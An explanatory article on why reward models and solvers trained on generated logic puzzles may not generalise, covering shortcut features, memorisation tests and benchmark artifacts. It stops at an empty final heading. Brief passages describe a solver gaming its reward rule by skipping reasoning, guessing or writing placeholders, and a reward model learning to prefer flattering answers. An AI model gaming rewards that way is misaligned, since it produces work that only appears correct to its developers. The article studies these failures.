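# Reward models trained on small synthetic puzzle datasets, and why their accuracy may not transfer

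## Reward models, puzzle datasets and the meaning of accuracy

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers. Developers of large language models use the scores to choose among several answers to the same question, or to train another model to produce answers that score higher. Reward models learn from examples of better and worse answers, and for many tasks people have to judge which are which. Logic puzzles are cheaper to label because a short program, the generator, can produce as many as a developer wants and compute the correct answer to each. Developers can also use the same puzzles to train a model to solve puzzles directly, with a program instead of a reward model checking its answers.

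Models that learn in either way often reach near-perfect accuracy on new puzzles from the same generator, but their accuracy on other puzzles or tasks can be far lower. An experiment with ordinary mathematics problems shows how large the gap can be. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems with better and worse solutions. The models scored the better solution higher on 97.1% of held-out problems from the same set, but chose correctly only 50.5% of the time on chat and programming questions, where random guessing would give 50%. Both figures are averages over six language models with one to eight billion parameters. On a different set of mathematics problems, the models scored 98.8%, so what they learned transferred to other mathematics but hardly at all to chat and programming.

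### Learning a score from pairs

Developers usually build a reward model out of an existing language model. They take off the part that predicts the next word and put in its place a linear layer, which turns the network's internal representation of a question x and an answer y into one number, r(x, y). Each training example consists of a question, a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻. Nobody has to say what number either answer deserves. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, connects the scores to the preference:

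P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, so equal scores give a probability of 0.5. The probability is 0.88 if the better answer leads by two points and 0.12 if it trails by two. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of −ln P over all pairs. The value of −ln P is 0.13 for a pair in the right order by two points and 2.13 for a pair in the wrong order by two points, so the mistakes dominate the updates.

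The formula uses only the difference between the scores, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of the field. Adding 100 to every score would not change any probability, and a score of 7 means nothing on its own. If each answer is labelled right or wrong, developers can instead train the model as a classifier that estimates the probability that the answer is right.

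The usual measure of success is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score:

pairwise accuracy = (pairs in the right order + ½ × ties) / all pairs

Scoring answers at random gives 50% accuracy at picking the better answer in a pair. Accuracy ignores how much higher the better answer scores, and it depends heavily on how hard the wrong answers are to tell from the right ones. In a puzzle experiment by Razin and colleagues, each question described a network of points and lines. The better answer was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to its start. The worse answer listed the same points in an order that did not form such a route, so the two answers looked alike. A reward model with about a billion parameters still reached 98.0% accuracy on held-out pairs.

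### Whole answers, single steps and exact rules

An outcome reward model scores a whole answer. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, given the question and the earlier steps. The step scores show where a solution goes wrong, but they require a label for every step. Two common labels are whether the step is correct and the chance that a solution continuing from it will end in the right answer. These can disagree, because a correct step may not help reach the answer. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison on school mathematics in which the two kinds of model picked solutions with similar rates of wrong final answers, 14.8% for the outcome model and 14.1% for the process model. Errors in the intermediate steps were rarer in the process model's picks, at 3.5% against 4.4% for the outcome model's.

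A rule-based reward is computed by a program rather than a learned scorer. The program compares the answer with the known correct one, or runs it against tests, and returns a number. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a report on training a general-purpose reasoning model, describes a rule that gives 1 to an answer that passes all its test cases and 0 to any other. Such rules need a correct answer or a precise specification to check against, so they cannot be used for most everyday questions.

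Puzzle training can fail to transfer in two ways. A reward model can misjudge answers unlike those in its training data. A solver can also learn methods that work only on the puzzles it was trained on, even if its reward was always accurate.

### What the score is for

In Best-of-K, the policy (the model that produces the answers) writes K answers to a question, and the one with the highest score becomes the output. The policy does not change. The method can pick out a correct answer that the policy produces only rarely, which a majority vote over the K answers would miss. But it is harder for the scorer than a single comparison. If one answer in 16 is correct, the scorer has to place it above all 15 others. A scorer that gets each comparison right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will succeed in about 63% of cases. Real errors tend to cluster, so this is only a rough guide. The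 type of reward model also matters. Liu and colleagues tabulate an experiment with 1,860 answers to each competition mathematics problem, in which choosing by an outcome reward model gave 72.4% correct answers and choosing by a process reward model gave 78.2%.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and an update makes the answers with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less so. Thousands of such updates can carry a policy a long way from its starting point, so developers often subtract a penalty:

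objective = expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ original model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The reward can come from a reward model or from a rule, and the procedure is otherwise the same.

### Knights and Knaves

Much of the research on puzzle training uses Knights and Knaves, a type of puzzle that the logician Raymond Smullyan popularised in a 1978 book. Each inhabitant of an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Each makes a statement, and the solver must work out which each one is. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two inhabitants. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

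If Zoey is a knight, Zoey's statement is true and Oliver is a knave. Oliver's statement joins two claims with "if and only if", so it is true when both claims are true or both are false. Here both are false, since Oliver is not a knight and Zoey is not a knave. Oliver's statement is therefore true, but a knave cannot make a true statement, so Zoey must be a knave. Zoey's statement is then false, which makes Oliver a knight. Both claims in Oliver's statement are now true, so the statement is true, as a knight's must be. The only solution is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

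*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that generates knights-and-knaves puzzles. It samples a statement for each inhabitant, then tries every possible assignment of knights and knaves. An assignment is a solution if each inhabitant is a knight exactly when that inhabitant's statement is true. The program keeps the puzzle only if there is exactly one solution. It tries four assignments for two inhabitants and 256 for eight.

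### One puzzle as data for a scorer and for a solver

A developer can make a training pair for an outcome reward model by using the puzzle as the question, "Zoey is a knave, Oliver is a knight" as the better answer and any of the three other assignments as the worse one. An eight-person puzzle has 255 wrong assignments, so it could supply 255 pairs. Xie, Huang and colleagues built data of nearly this form to test whether a model's internal activity differed between correct and incorrect conclusions. They attached 200 of each to puzzles, with each conclusion about a single inhabitant. Their software also writes step-by-step solutions, and in one experiment they replaced a step with one from a different puzzle. This gives the location of the error, a label that process reward models need and human annotators are slow to provide.

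Training a solver on a puzzle requires only the correct answer and a rule for checking responses. Under the rule Xie, Gao and colleagues used, a response earns 1 point if it sets out its reasoning and final answer in the required format, and loses 1 if it does not. It earns a further 2 points if the final answer names every inhabitant's role correctly, loses 1.5 if any role is wrong, and loses 2 if the checking program cannot find an answer. Even this simple rule took several attempts, because under early versions the model skipped the reasoning, guessed repeatedly, or filled the space for reasoning with a placeholder phrase. The check on the final answer is exact, but a lucky guess passes it just as a correct deduction does, and on a two-person puzzle a guess is right one time in four.

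Such puzzles appeal to researchers because the correct answer is not in dispute. Researchers can also set the difficulty by changing the number of inhabitants and the complexity of their statements, whereas collections of mathematics problems mix easy and hard items without any control. New puzzles are easy to generate, and a new one is very unlikely to have appeared in a language model's pretraining data.

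Checking is also easier to automate than solving. *ReSyn* (2026) describes training on tasks for which a language model writes the checking program. The model can write a checker by stating the rules, without having to solve each problem. Rewards from these checkers raised another model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks by about 14% in relative terms, compared with about 4% for rewards based on worked-out answers.

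General-purpose models are still trained partly on generated puzzles. The training mixture in *Apriel-Reasoner* includes about 12,000 tasks of 29 puzzle types, such as Sudoku and Minesweeper, each with its own checking program.

### Few examples and narrow distributions

A small synthetic dataset can be limited because it contains few examples or because it comes from a narrow distribution, meaning that all its examples are of one kind. These two limits are easy to confuse. Knowing the size of the problem space, the set of all puzzles the rules allow, helps to tell them apart.

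In the generator of Xie, Huang and colleagues, the simplest statements say that some inhabitant is lying or is telling the truth. With two inhabitants, there are four simple statements. Each can be negated, which adds four more. Any two different simple statements can also be joined, in either order, by one of four connectives ("and", "or", "if ... then" and "if and only if"), which adds 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. Each inhabitant therefore has 56 possible statements, and two inhabitants have 56², or about 3,100, possible puzzles. Many of these are excluded because they have no solution or more than one. So few remain that the dataset includes only 200 two-person puzzles for training, compared with 1,000 for every larger size.

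With eight inhabitants, the same count gives 992 possible statements for each inhabitant and 992⁸, or about 10²⁴, possible puzzles. Roughly 30% of them have a unique solution. A training set of 1,000 covers about one in 3 × 10²⁰ of these, so no model could succeed on new eight-person puzzles by having seen most of them in training.

By this measure the eight-person training set is tiny and the two-person set is not. The eight-person space is large but as narrow as the two-person one, because every puzzle in it concerns knights and knaves, uses the same few connectives and follows the same sentence templates. Generating a million more puzzles would cover more of that space without adding new kinds of puzzle. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes training on 400,000 puzzles, which is a lot of data, but all of them are Sudoku. The *Apriel-Reasoner*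 mixture has only 12,000 tasks, or about 400 per puzzle type, but they cover 29 types.

Ordinary testing on held-out puzzles of the same kind usually reveals overfitting, because the model's score falls. In the same 2026 paper on flow language models, for example, accuracy on held-out arithmetic puzzles whose target is always 24 peaked at 44.0% after 20 passes through the training data and fell to 34.1% after 40. Such testing doesn't reveal narrowness, because the held-out puzzles are as narrow as the training puzzles.

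### Accuracy on which items?

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new items sampled in the same way as the training items. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on items sampled differently or taken from another task. Both definitions depend on how items are sampled, which is more specific than which items are possible. For example, the Knights and Knaves generator first chooses a type of statement, with equal chances for each type, and then fills in the details. There are fewer possible plain statements than "and" statements, so any particular plain statement appears more often than any particular "and" statement. A test set that gave every possible puzzle the same chance would follow the same rules but still be out-of-distribution.

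Studies differ on how much test puzzles must differ from training puzzles to count as out-of-distribution. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) classifies new puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 as in-distribution and puzzles of sizes 8 to 10 as out-of-distribution. Xie, Gao and colleagues trained their solver on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven inhabitants and treated eight-person puzzles as out-of-distribution, though they also tested it on competition mathematics, where they report gains. *SAT-RL* (2026), a more recent study of solvers that train on logic puzzles, uses a separate collection of puzzles and a mathematics competition, AIME 2025, as its out-of-distribution tests. Adding one inhabitant changes the task much less than changing the subject does, so success on slightly larger puzzles is weak evidence of success in another subject. Keeping test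 items out of the training set also doesn't ensure that they differ meaningfully from the training items. Xie, Huang and colleagues found that models with near-perfect accuracy on their training puzzles often failed on slightly altered versions.

Accuracy also means different things for solvers and scorers. A solver usually gets credit only if it names every inhabitant's role correctly, which blind guessing achieves on 25% of two-person puzzles and 0.4% of eight-person ones. A scorer that guesses reaches 50% pairwise accuracy at any puzzle size. On eight-person puzzles, 60% accuracy is therefore far above chance for a solver but close to chance for a scorer judging pairs.

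Each test item for a reward model includes the answers as well as the puzzle. A developer might train a reward model on wrong answers made by flipping roles at random, then use it to judge the mistakes of an actual policy, which may be more plausible and come with pages of argument. The answers would then be out of distribution even though the puzzles were not. Liu and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of shift from changes in the questions or the subject, and note that different language models' answers to the same question vary in length and structure.

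## How a puzzle generator gives away the answer

Out-of-distribution accuracy can collapse even when the test puzzles follow the same rules, use the same words and come in the same sizes as the training puzzles. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* using SimpleLogic, a family of yes-or-no puzzles. They trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules. BERT takes in the puzzle and the conclusion together and outputs one verdict, without writing out any reasoning. Most outcome reward models work the same way, so the experiment is as relevant to models that score answers as it is to models that solve puzzles.

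### The puzzles and the two generators

Every SimpleLogic puzzle is about one person. In one puzzle, Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the query is whether she is dull. Three of the puzzle's many rules prove that she is: if lonely, then tame; if tame, then friendly; if friendly, then dull. The answer is therefore true, and the puzzle's reasoning depth is 3 because the shortest proof takes three steps. If no chain of rules leads from the facts to the query, the answer is false, and the depth is how far a search must go before it fails.

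Each puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a fixed list of 150, and up to four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions, and depths range from 0 to 6. The adjectives' ordinary English meanings don't help solve the puzzle. A program can find the answer by forward chaining, which means applying every rule whose conditions are all true, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating until nothing new appears.

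Sampling every possible puzzle with equal probability would make a poor dataset. Large puzzles so outnumber small ones that over 99.99% of the sample would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two generators that produce puzzles in a wider range of sizes.

Rule-Priority chooses the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills in the facts and rules at random, picks a query and finally computes the answer. Suppose it has six adjectives, A to F. It draws the facts B and C and three rules: A and B give D, B gives E, and B and C give F. Forward chaining adds E and F. No fact or rule makes A true, so A and D are both false.

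Label-Priority works in the opposite direction. It first labels B, C, E and F true and A and D false, then samples facts and rules consistent with those labels. It could produce the same three rules, but it would reject "if B, then D" because that rule would make D true. It also arranges the adjectives in layers. Each adjective above the bottom layer gets a rule whose conditions come from the layer below and have the same label as the adjective. If the adjective is true, this rule proves it. If the adjective is false, the rule never applies because its conditions are false.

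Either generator can produce any SimpleLogic puzzle. They differ only in how often they produce it.

### A network that could have solved every puzzle

Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with n layers can solve any SimpleLogic puzzle that needs at most n − 2 steps, by working out suitable weights by hand. This ruled out the possibility that BERT failed simply because it was too small for the task.

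In their construction, the first layer turns the text into a list of rules, each with three slots for conditions and one for the conclusion. Dummy conditions that are always true fill any empty slots. Each later layer then performs one round of forward chaining. Its attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, looks up each condition among the conclusions reached so far. The result is a value between 0.8 and 1 for a condition that is true and between 0 and 0.2 for one that is not. If s is the sum of the three values, the layer gives the rule's conclusion the value

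v = 10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)]

If all three conditions are true, they add up to at least 2.4, so v = 1, but if any is false, the sum is at most 2.2, so v = 0. With the hand-built weights, the 12-layer version of BERT in the experiment solved puzzles up to depth 10 with 100% accuracy. The proof shows that the right weights exist, but not that training will find them.

### High accuracy on one generator, near chance on the other

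Zhang and colleagues sampled 560,000 puzzles from each generator, 80,000 at each depth, and set some aside for testing. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent at each depth, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
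| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | LP* (altered Label-Priority) | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

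After training on Rule-Priority puzzles, BERT scored 95.5% on new depth-6 puzzles from the same generator but 57.3% on depth-6 puzzles from Label-Priority. When it was trained on Label-Priority instead, its accuracy on Rule-Priority puzzles fell to 53.0% at depth 2, then rose to 69.2% at depth 6. A model that followed the rules step by step would be unlikely to improve on longer chains, because they give it more chances to make a mistake.

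Training on both generators did not solve the problem, although it seemed to at first. When the researchers altered Label-Priority so that true conclusions tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth 6 on the resulting set, LP*, was 55.2%.

A shortage of data can't explain these results. BERT trained on hundreds of thousands of puzzles, and the generator could produce any puzzle in the problem space. However, the generator chose puzzles with a narrow set of probabilities, and a larger sample from it would have had the same probabilities.

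### Counting rules instead of following them

Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to statistical features, which are properties of a puzzle that predict its answer without reasoning. The simplest is the number of rules, because an extra rule can make a false conclusion true but never the reverse. In the six-adjective example, four adjectives are true. Adding "if C, then A" makes A true, and D then follows from A and B. All six adjectives are now true, so the chance that a randomly chosen query is true rises from two in three to certainty.

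Puzzles with more rules therefore tend to have more true answers, unless the dataset's makers deliberately prevented it. This correlation appears under Rule-Priority, Label-Priority and uniform sampling, but its strength at each rule count differs among them. A model that has learned the correlation from one generator will misjudge puzzles from another.

In the Rule-Priority data, the number of rules in a puzzle helps predict its answer. The answer is "true" for 49.9% of the 6,860 puzzles with 38 rules and for 92.7% of the 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules. A classifier that answers "true" whenever a puzzle has more than 40 rules, and "false" otherwise, is right on about 3,437 of the smaller puzzles and 2,152 of the larger ones, which is 5,589 out of 9,182, or 60.9%. It doesn't use the query or the content of any fact or rule. If a different generator made half the puzzles true at both sizes, the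 same classifier would score 50%.

To test whether BERT used this feature, the researchers built a balanced version of the Rule-Priority data. They discarded puzzles until half were true at each rule count up to 80, without changing the mix of rule counts. At depth 6, the BERT trained on the original data scored 95.5% on ordinary puzzles and 88.3% on balanced ones. Some of that drop arises because the balanced puzzles are harder. Even a BERT trained on them scored 94.4% on them, compared with 97.0% on ordinary puzzles. The rest suggests that the original model relied on the rule count, or on something that varies with it. Removing this one feature from the training data also raised depth-6 accuracy on Label-Priority from 57.3% to 68.1%, but most of the gap between Label-Priority and Rule-Priority accuracy remained.

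Other features are easy to find. The number of facts is one, and the average number of adjectives per rule is another, because rules with many conditions apply less often. Removing several at once quickly becomes expensive. If a share p of the puzzles with some feature value is true, and p is above one half, balancing keeps only 2(1 − p) of them. The developer must then generate k times as many puzzles to end up with the same number:

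k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

Among Rule-Priority puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so k is more than 5. If the average rule length is also between 2.65 and 2.75 adjectives, 97.5% are true and k is 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are true and k is about 56. These figures are minimums because each covers one combination of values, and other combinations are more lopsided. Many features may also be too complicated for anyone to think of. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all of these features at once is infeasible.

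Their estimate assumes that the developer filters an existing generator's output, but a developer can also design the generator so that the known shortcuts don't work. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) did this for a simpler task, finding the next step on a path through a network of one-way links, which is equivalent to proving a conclusion from rules with one condition each. Random networks rarely required looking more than a step or two ahead, and a small model trained on them did badly on puzzles that needed five. A model trained on puzzles from a generator that spread the required lookahead evenly and made the obvious heuristics useless was nearly perfect on all the test distributions. A well-designed generator can thus teach a model a general method for small puzzles, but this took 883 million examples, far more than a few thousand. A model trained on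 lookaheads of up to 12 steps managed 13 and 14 but nothing longer, and models still struggled to learn to search larger networks even when they could write out intermediate steps.

### Wrong answers that mark themselves

The way developers create wrong answers for reward-model data can also leave clues. Suppose a developer corrupts correct Knights and Knaves solutions by inserting a step from another puzzle. The inserted step may name an inhabitant who doesn't appear in the original puzzle. A reward model could then reach near-perfect pairwise accuracy by checking names, but it would be useless for catching logical errors in a policy's solutions when the names are correct.

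*RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test of reward models, had a similar problem. Its mathematics pairs matched reference solutions with wrong solutions generated by a version of GPT-4. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed that every correct solution put its final answer in a typeset box, while every wrong one put it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, the accuracy of leading reward models fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. The models were not relying on the format alone, because their accuracy would then have fallen below 50%.

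*AceMath* (2024) explains that the human-written solutions are also typically shorter and less detailed than the machine-written ones. RewardMATH, the dataset Razin and colleagues used to train their reward models, reduces this difference by using a GPT-4 rewrite as the correct solution. Most reward models pick that solution over nine wrong ones only about 30% of the time or less. Choosing among ten candidates, as in Best-of-K, is harder than choosing between two, but a model with 95% pairwise accuracy would still succeed about 63% of the time if its errors were independent.

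Features other than layout can also act as clues. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a reward model trained on pairs in which the better answer usually flattered the user. The model misranked pairs in which the better answer did not flatter the user. Another possible clue is how predictable the text is to a language model.

One way to look for such clues is to hide the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a four-billion-parameter model, trained to pick the correct option without seeing the question, scored 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Logic puzzles suit this check especially well because an answer such as "Zoey is a knave, Oliver is a knight" can't be judged right or wrong without the puzzle. A scorer that gets above 50% without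 it must therefore be using a regularity in the data.

The result is harder to interpret for mathematics. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had a reward model choose among 16 solutions to each problem. Its choices averaged 66.5% correct over four test sets with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for the policy alone. But a worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a scorer can check much of it for consistency without seeing the question. Changing the numbers in the question did shift the scores considerably, so the reward model used the question when it had one.

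Developers can make wrong answers harder to spot. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a benchmark that takes its better answers from a single model and creates the worse ones by inserting errors into them, sometimes by changing one word, so that both share a style. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) paraphrased its answers and found that reward models' preferences persisted, which suggests that stock phrases did not drive the scores.

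Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, take similar care with step-by-step logic. Their program starts from a verified proof, inserts an error at one step and recomputes the later steps as if the error were true. Without the recomputation, the false step would contradict the next one and reveal where the error was. The program also checks that the false step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and the correct and incorrect versions use the same names and background. Process reward models trained on this data were better at choosing among eight sampled answers to logic problems, raising the average score from 52.8% to 59.1% with one base model and from 56.7% to 61.5% with another. But the errors come from a fixed set of templates, and a policy can make mistakes that no template covers.

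Realistic errors don't guarantee useful training either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that inserted multiplication errors covered nearly all the mistakes a solver made on its own, but training on the inserted errors did not teach the solver to correct itself.

### Larger models that reason in text

The BERT in the 2022 experiment was small by current standards and had to answer in a single pass, while newer solvers can write out thousands of words of reasoning first. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) generated 3,600 SimpleLogic-style puzzles with depths of up to 11, and another 3,600 with strings of random characters in place of the adjectives. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 100% on both sets. A model that depended on statistical features could not have done this, because they almost never settle an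 answer with certainty. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% on the ordinary puzzles but only about 65% on the random strings. That drop shows sensitivity to unfamiliar wording, which is a different weakness from reliance on rule counts.

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, came closer to testing the statistical features directly. They used 3-SAT, in which a solver must find true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of constraints. The ratio of constraints to variables can give away the answer, much as the rule count does. Puzzles with a low ratio nearly always have a solution, and those with a high ratio almost never do. At a ratio of about 4.27 the chances are even, so the ratio doesn't help predict the answer. Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well at the extremes but scored only about 10%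 around the even point. DeepSeek R1, which had been trained to reason at length, did better around the even point than the others did on the easy puzzles. It was also almost perfect on Horn-SAT, the class of problems that includes SimpleLogic. Puzzles near the even point are also the hardest for conventional solving programs, so losing the clue from the ratio explains only part of the other models' decline, and perhaps a small part.

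The clearest evidence that strong models can still benefit from patterns in a generator's output comes from *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its generator writes a set of premises and a statement, and the solver must say whether the statement is true, false or uncertain. When the answer is uncertain, the statement is a sentence taken from outside the argument. The longest run of words that such a statement shares with the premises averages 2.5 words, compared with more than 10 for true and false statements. A simple rule that checks for shared wording and negation phrases scores 71.8%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Six of the ten language models tested scored lower than the rule.

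Chen and colleagues then rescored the models and the human participants on only the items that the rule gets wrong. DeepSeek R1 fell from 80.9% to 66.2%, and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, fell from 88.8% to 83.2%. The human participants rose from 73.0% to 77.8%, although there were only 18 of them. Shared wording probably doesn't explain the models' whole drop, because they answer "uncertain" too often and the correct answer to most of these items is true or false.

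Models that write out their reasoning depend less on clues, but they still use them. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) compared models with and without reasoning in 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning improved accuracy in 27 of them when the model had the full question, but in only 15 when it had just the answer options. Most of the benefit seems to come from working on the question, though the written reasoning sometimes showed models using shallow clues. In a small arithmetic experiment, *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) found that models trained to write an intermediate result were more likely to bypass it when one of the numbers made the final answer easy to guess.

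GPT-5's perfect scores show that the 2022 accuracy figures are not an upper limit on what language models can learn. But none of the newer tests trains a model on one generator's puzzles and then tests it on another's, as the original experiment did, so they don't show what a large reasoning model would learn from such training. The original result applies most directly to standard reward models, which, like BERT, have to reach a verdict without writing out any reasoning. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that such a model needs only about as much computation as generating a single token, or word fragment.

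## Memorising puzzles while learning to solve them

A model can also do well on its training puzzles by memorising their answers. Testing on held-out puzzles reveals a model that only memorises, but a model may memorise some answers and work out others, and its accuracy on the training puzzles doesn't show which answers it memorised. Xie, Huang and colleagues built their Knights and Knaves software partly to measure how much a model does of each.

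They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains an existing model to imitate given answers, on Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama3-8B and OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini. They trained a separate copy of each model for each puzzle size, using 1,000 puzzles, or 200 for puzzles with two inhabitants. For some copies, the training data contained only the puzzles and final answers, while for others it also included step-by-step solutions from the software. Training made 50 passes through the puzzles for Llama3-8B, but only five for GPT-4o-mini because of the cost.

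### A score for memorisation

A student who has learned the method can usually still solve a problem after a small change, but a student who has only memorised the answer can't. The memorisation score applies this idea to a set of puzzles:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a local perturbation, a small change that preserves the solution method and difficulty. If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles, and still solves 36 of those 90 after each is changed, its consistency ratio is 36/90 = 0.4. Its score is therefore 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54, meaning that it solves 54 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form.

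A low score is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy, because a model that solves few puzzles also scores low. A model that solves only ten of the puzzles, and still solves four of those after the change, scores 0.06.

The score can also be above zero when a model has memorised nothing. If a model has an independent 50% chance of solving any puzzle, original or changed, it will solve about 50 of the 100 originals and fail about 25 of those after the change. Its score will be about 0.25, the most that independent luck can produce on average. It therefore helps to compare scores on training puzzles with scores on new ones. Xie, Huang and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models were generally less consistent on solved training puzzles than on solved test puzzles, especially with five or eight inhabitants. There was little difference with three inhabitants.

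### Six ways to change a puzzle

The software can change a puzzle in six ways. The table shows each change applied to the earlier puzzle, in which Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. In the original answer, Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

| Change | New version | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Changed statement | Zoey says that Oliver or Zoey is a knight | Both are knaves |
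| Changed leaf | Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knight | Zoey is a knight, Oliver is a knave |
| New names | Zoey and Oliver become Ondine and Zephyr | Ondine is a knave, Zephyr is a knight |
| New role names | Knights and knaves become saints and sinners | Zoey is a sinner, Oliver is a saint |
| Reordered statements | Oliver's statement comes first | Same as the original |
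| Swapped roles | "Knight" and "knave" trade places throughout, so knaves tell the truth | Zoey is a knight, Oliver is a knave |

A leaf is the smallest claim inside a statement, such as "Zoey is a knave". Changing a leaf or a whole statement alters the logic of the puzzle. The software tries replacements until the puzzle has exactly one solution and that solution differs from the original, so repeating a memorised answer always fails. It stops after 2,000 attempts if none works. It found a suitable leaf change for only 76% of puzzles with two inhabitants, but for every puzzle with seven or eight.

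The other four changes affect only the wording. A model that recognises the puzzle despite new names or a new order can still repeat the answer it memorised, so success on these versions is weaker evidence of reasoning.

### Results on the training puzzles

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini solved 42% of three-person puzzles and 1% of eight-person puzzles. Afterwards it solved nearly all its training puzzles at the easier sizes, whether or not the training data included worked solutions. Llama3-8B also reached high training accuracy from answers alone, but it struggled to learn from worked solutions.

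Much of this accuracy disappeared when the puzzles were changed. Memorisation scores on eight-person training puzzles were about 50% under several kinds of change, meaning that the models could solve roughly half of those puzzles in their original form but not after the change. Memorisation scores were higher for larger puzzles, and higher when the logic was changed than when the wording was. GPT-4o-mini generally scored lower than Llama3-8B.

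When the roles were swapped, the models gave almost no correct answers, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score reached about 80%. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems, because a solver that reasoned perfectly but kept the usual meaning of "knight" would score exactly 0%. Each answer makes every statement either true or false. The usual rules require a knight's statement to be true, and the swapped rules require it to be false, so no answer can satisfy both. Xie, Huang and colleagues also suspect that the models assumed knights were truthful. They call the swap "somewhat adversarial" and rely mainly on the other changes.

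### Better results on new puzzles

The models' accuracy on new puzzles kept rising as they memorised more of the training puzzles. Their memorisation score rose even though they failed on a smaller share of the training puzzles they had solved when those puzzles were changed, because they were solving more puzzles overall. For example, a model might solve 20 out of 100 puzzles early in training and fail on 16 of them after a change, which gives a failure rate of 80% and a score of 0.16. If it later solves 90 and fails on 45, the failure rate drops to 50% but the score rises to 0.45.

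Training on puzzles of one size generally improved performance on larger and smaller ones, with the greatest gains on puzzles with up to six people. Xie, Huang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, without worked solutions. It then solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, compared with 0.4% for blind guessing. Llama3-8B, trained in the same way, solved 87% of three-person puzzles. Memorised answers can't explain these results, because there are so many possible eight-person puzzles and the training data contained no three-person ones.

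Models trained on harder puzzles sometimes struggled with easier ones. After training on worked solutions to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini did poorly on two-person puzzles, sometimes repeating the same assumptions without reaching a conclusion. The copy trained only on answers did not have this problem. Llama3-8B's accuracy on two-person puzzles also fell when its training on eight-person puzzles went on too long.

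These tests all used the same generator, so they can't rule out shortcuts that work at every size. Xie, Huang and colleagues ask whether the models learned rules that solve only some of the puzzles, but leave the question open.

### Internal states and wrong answers

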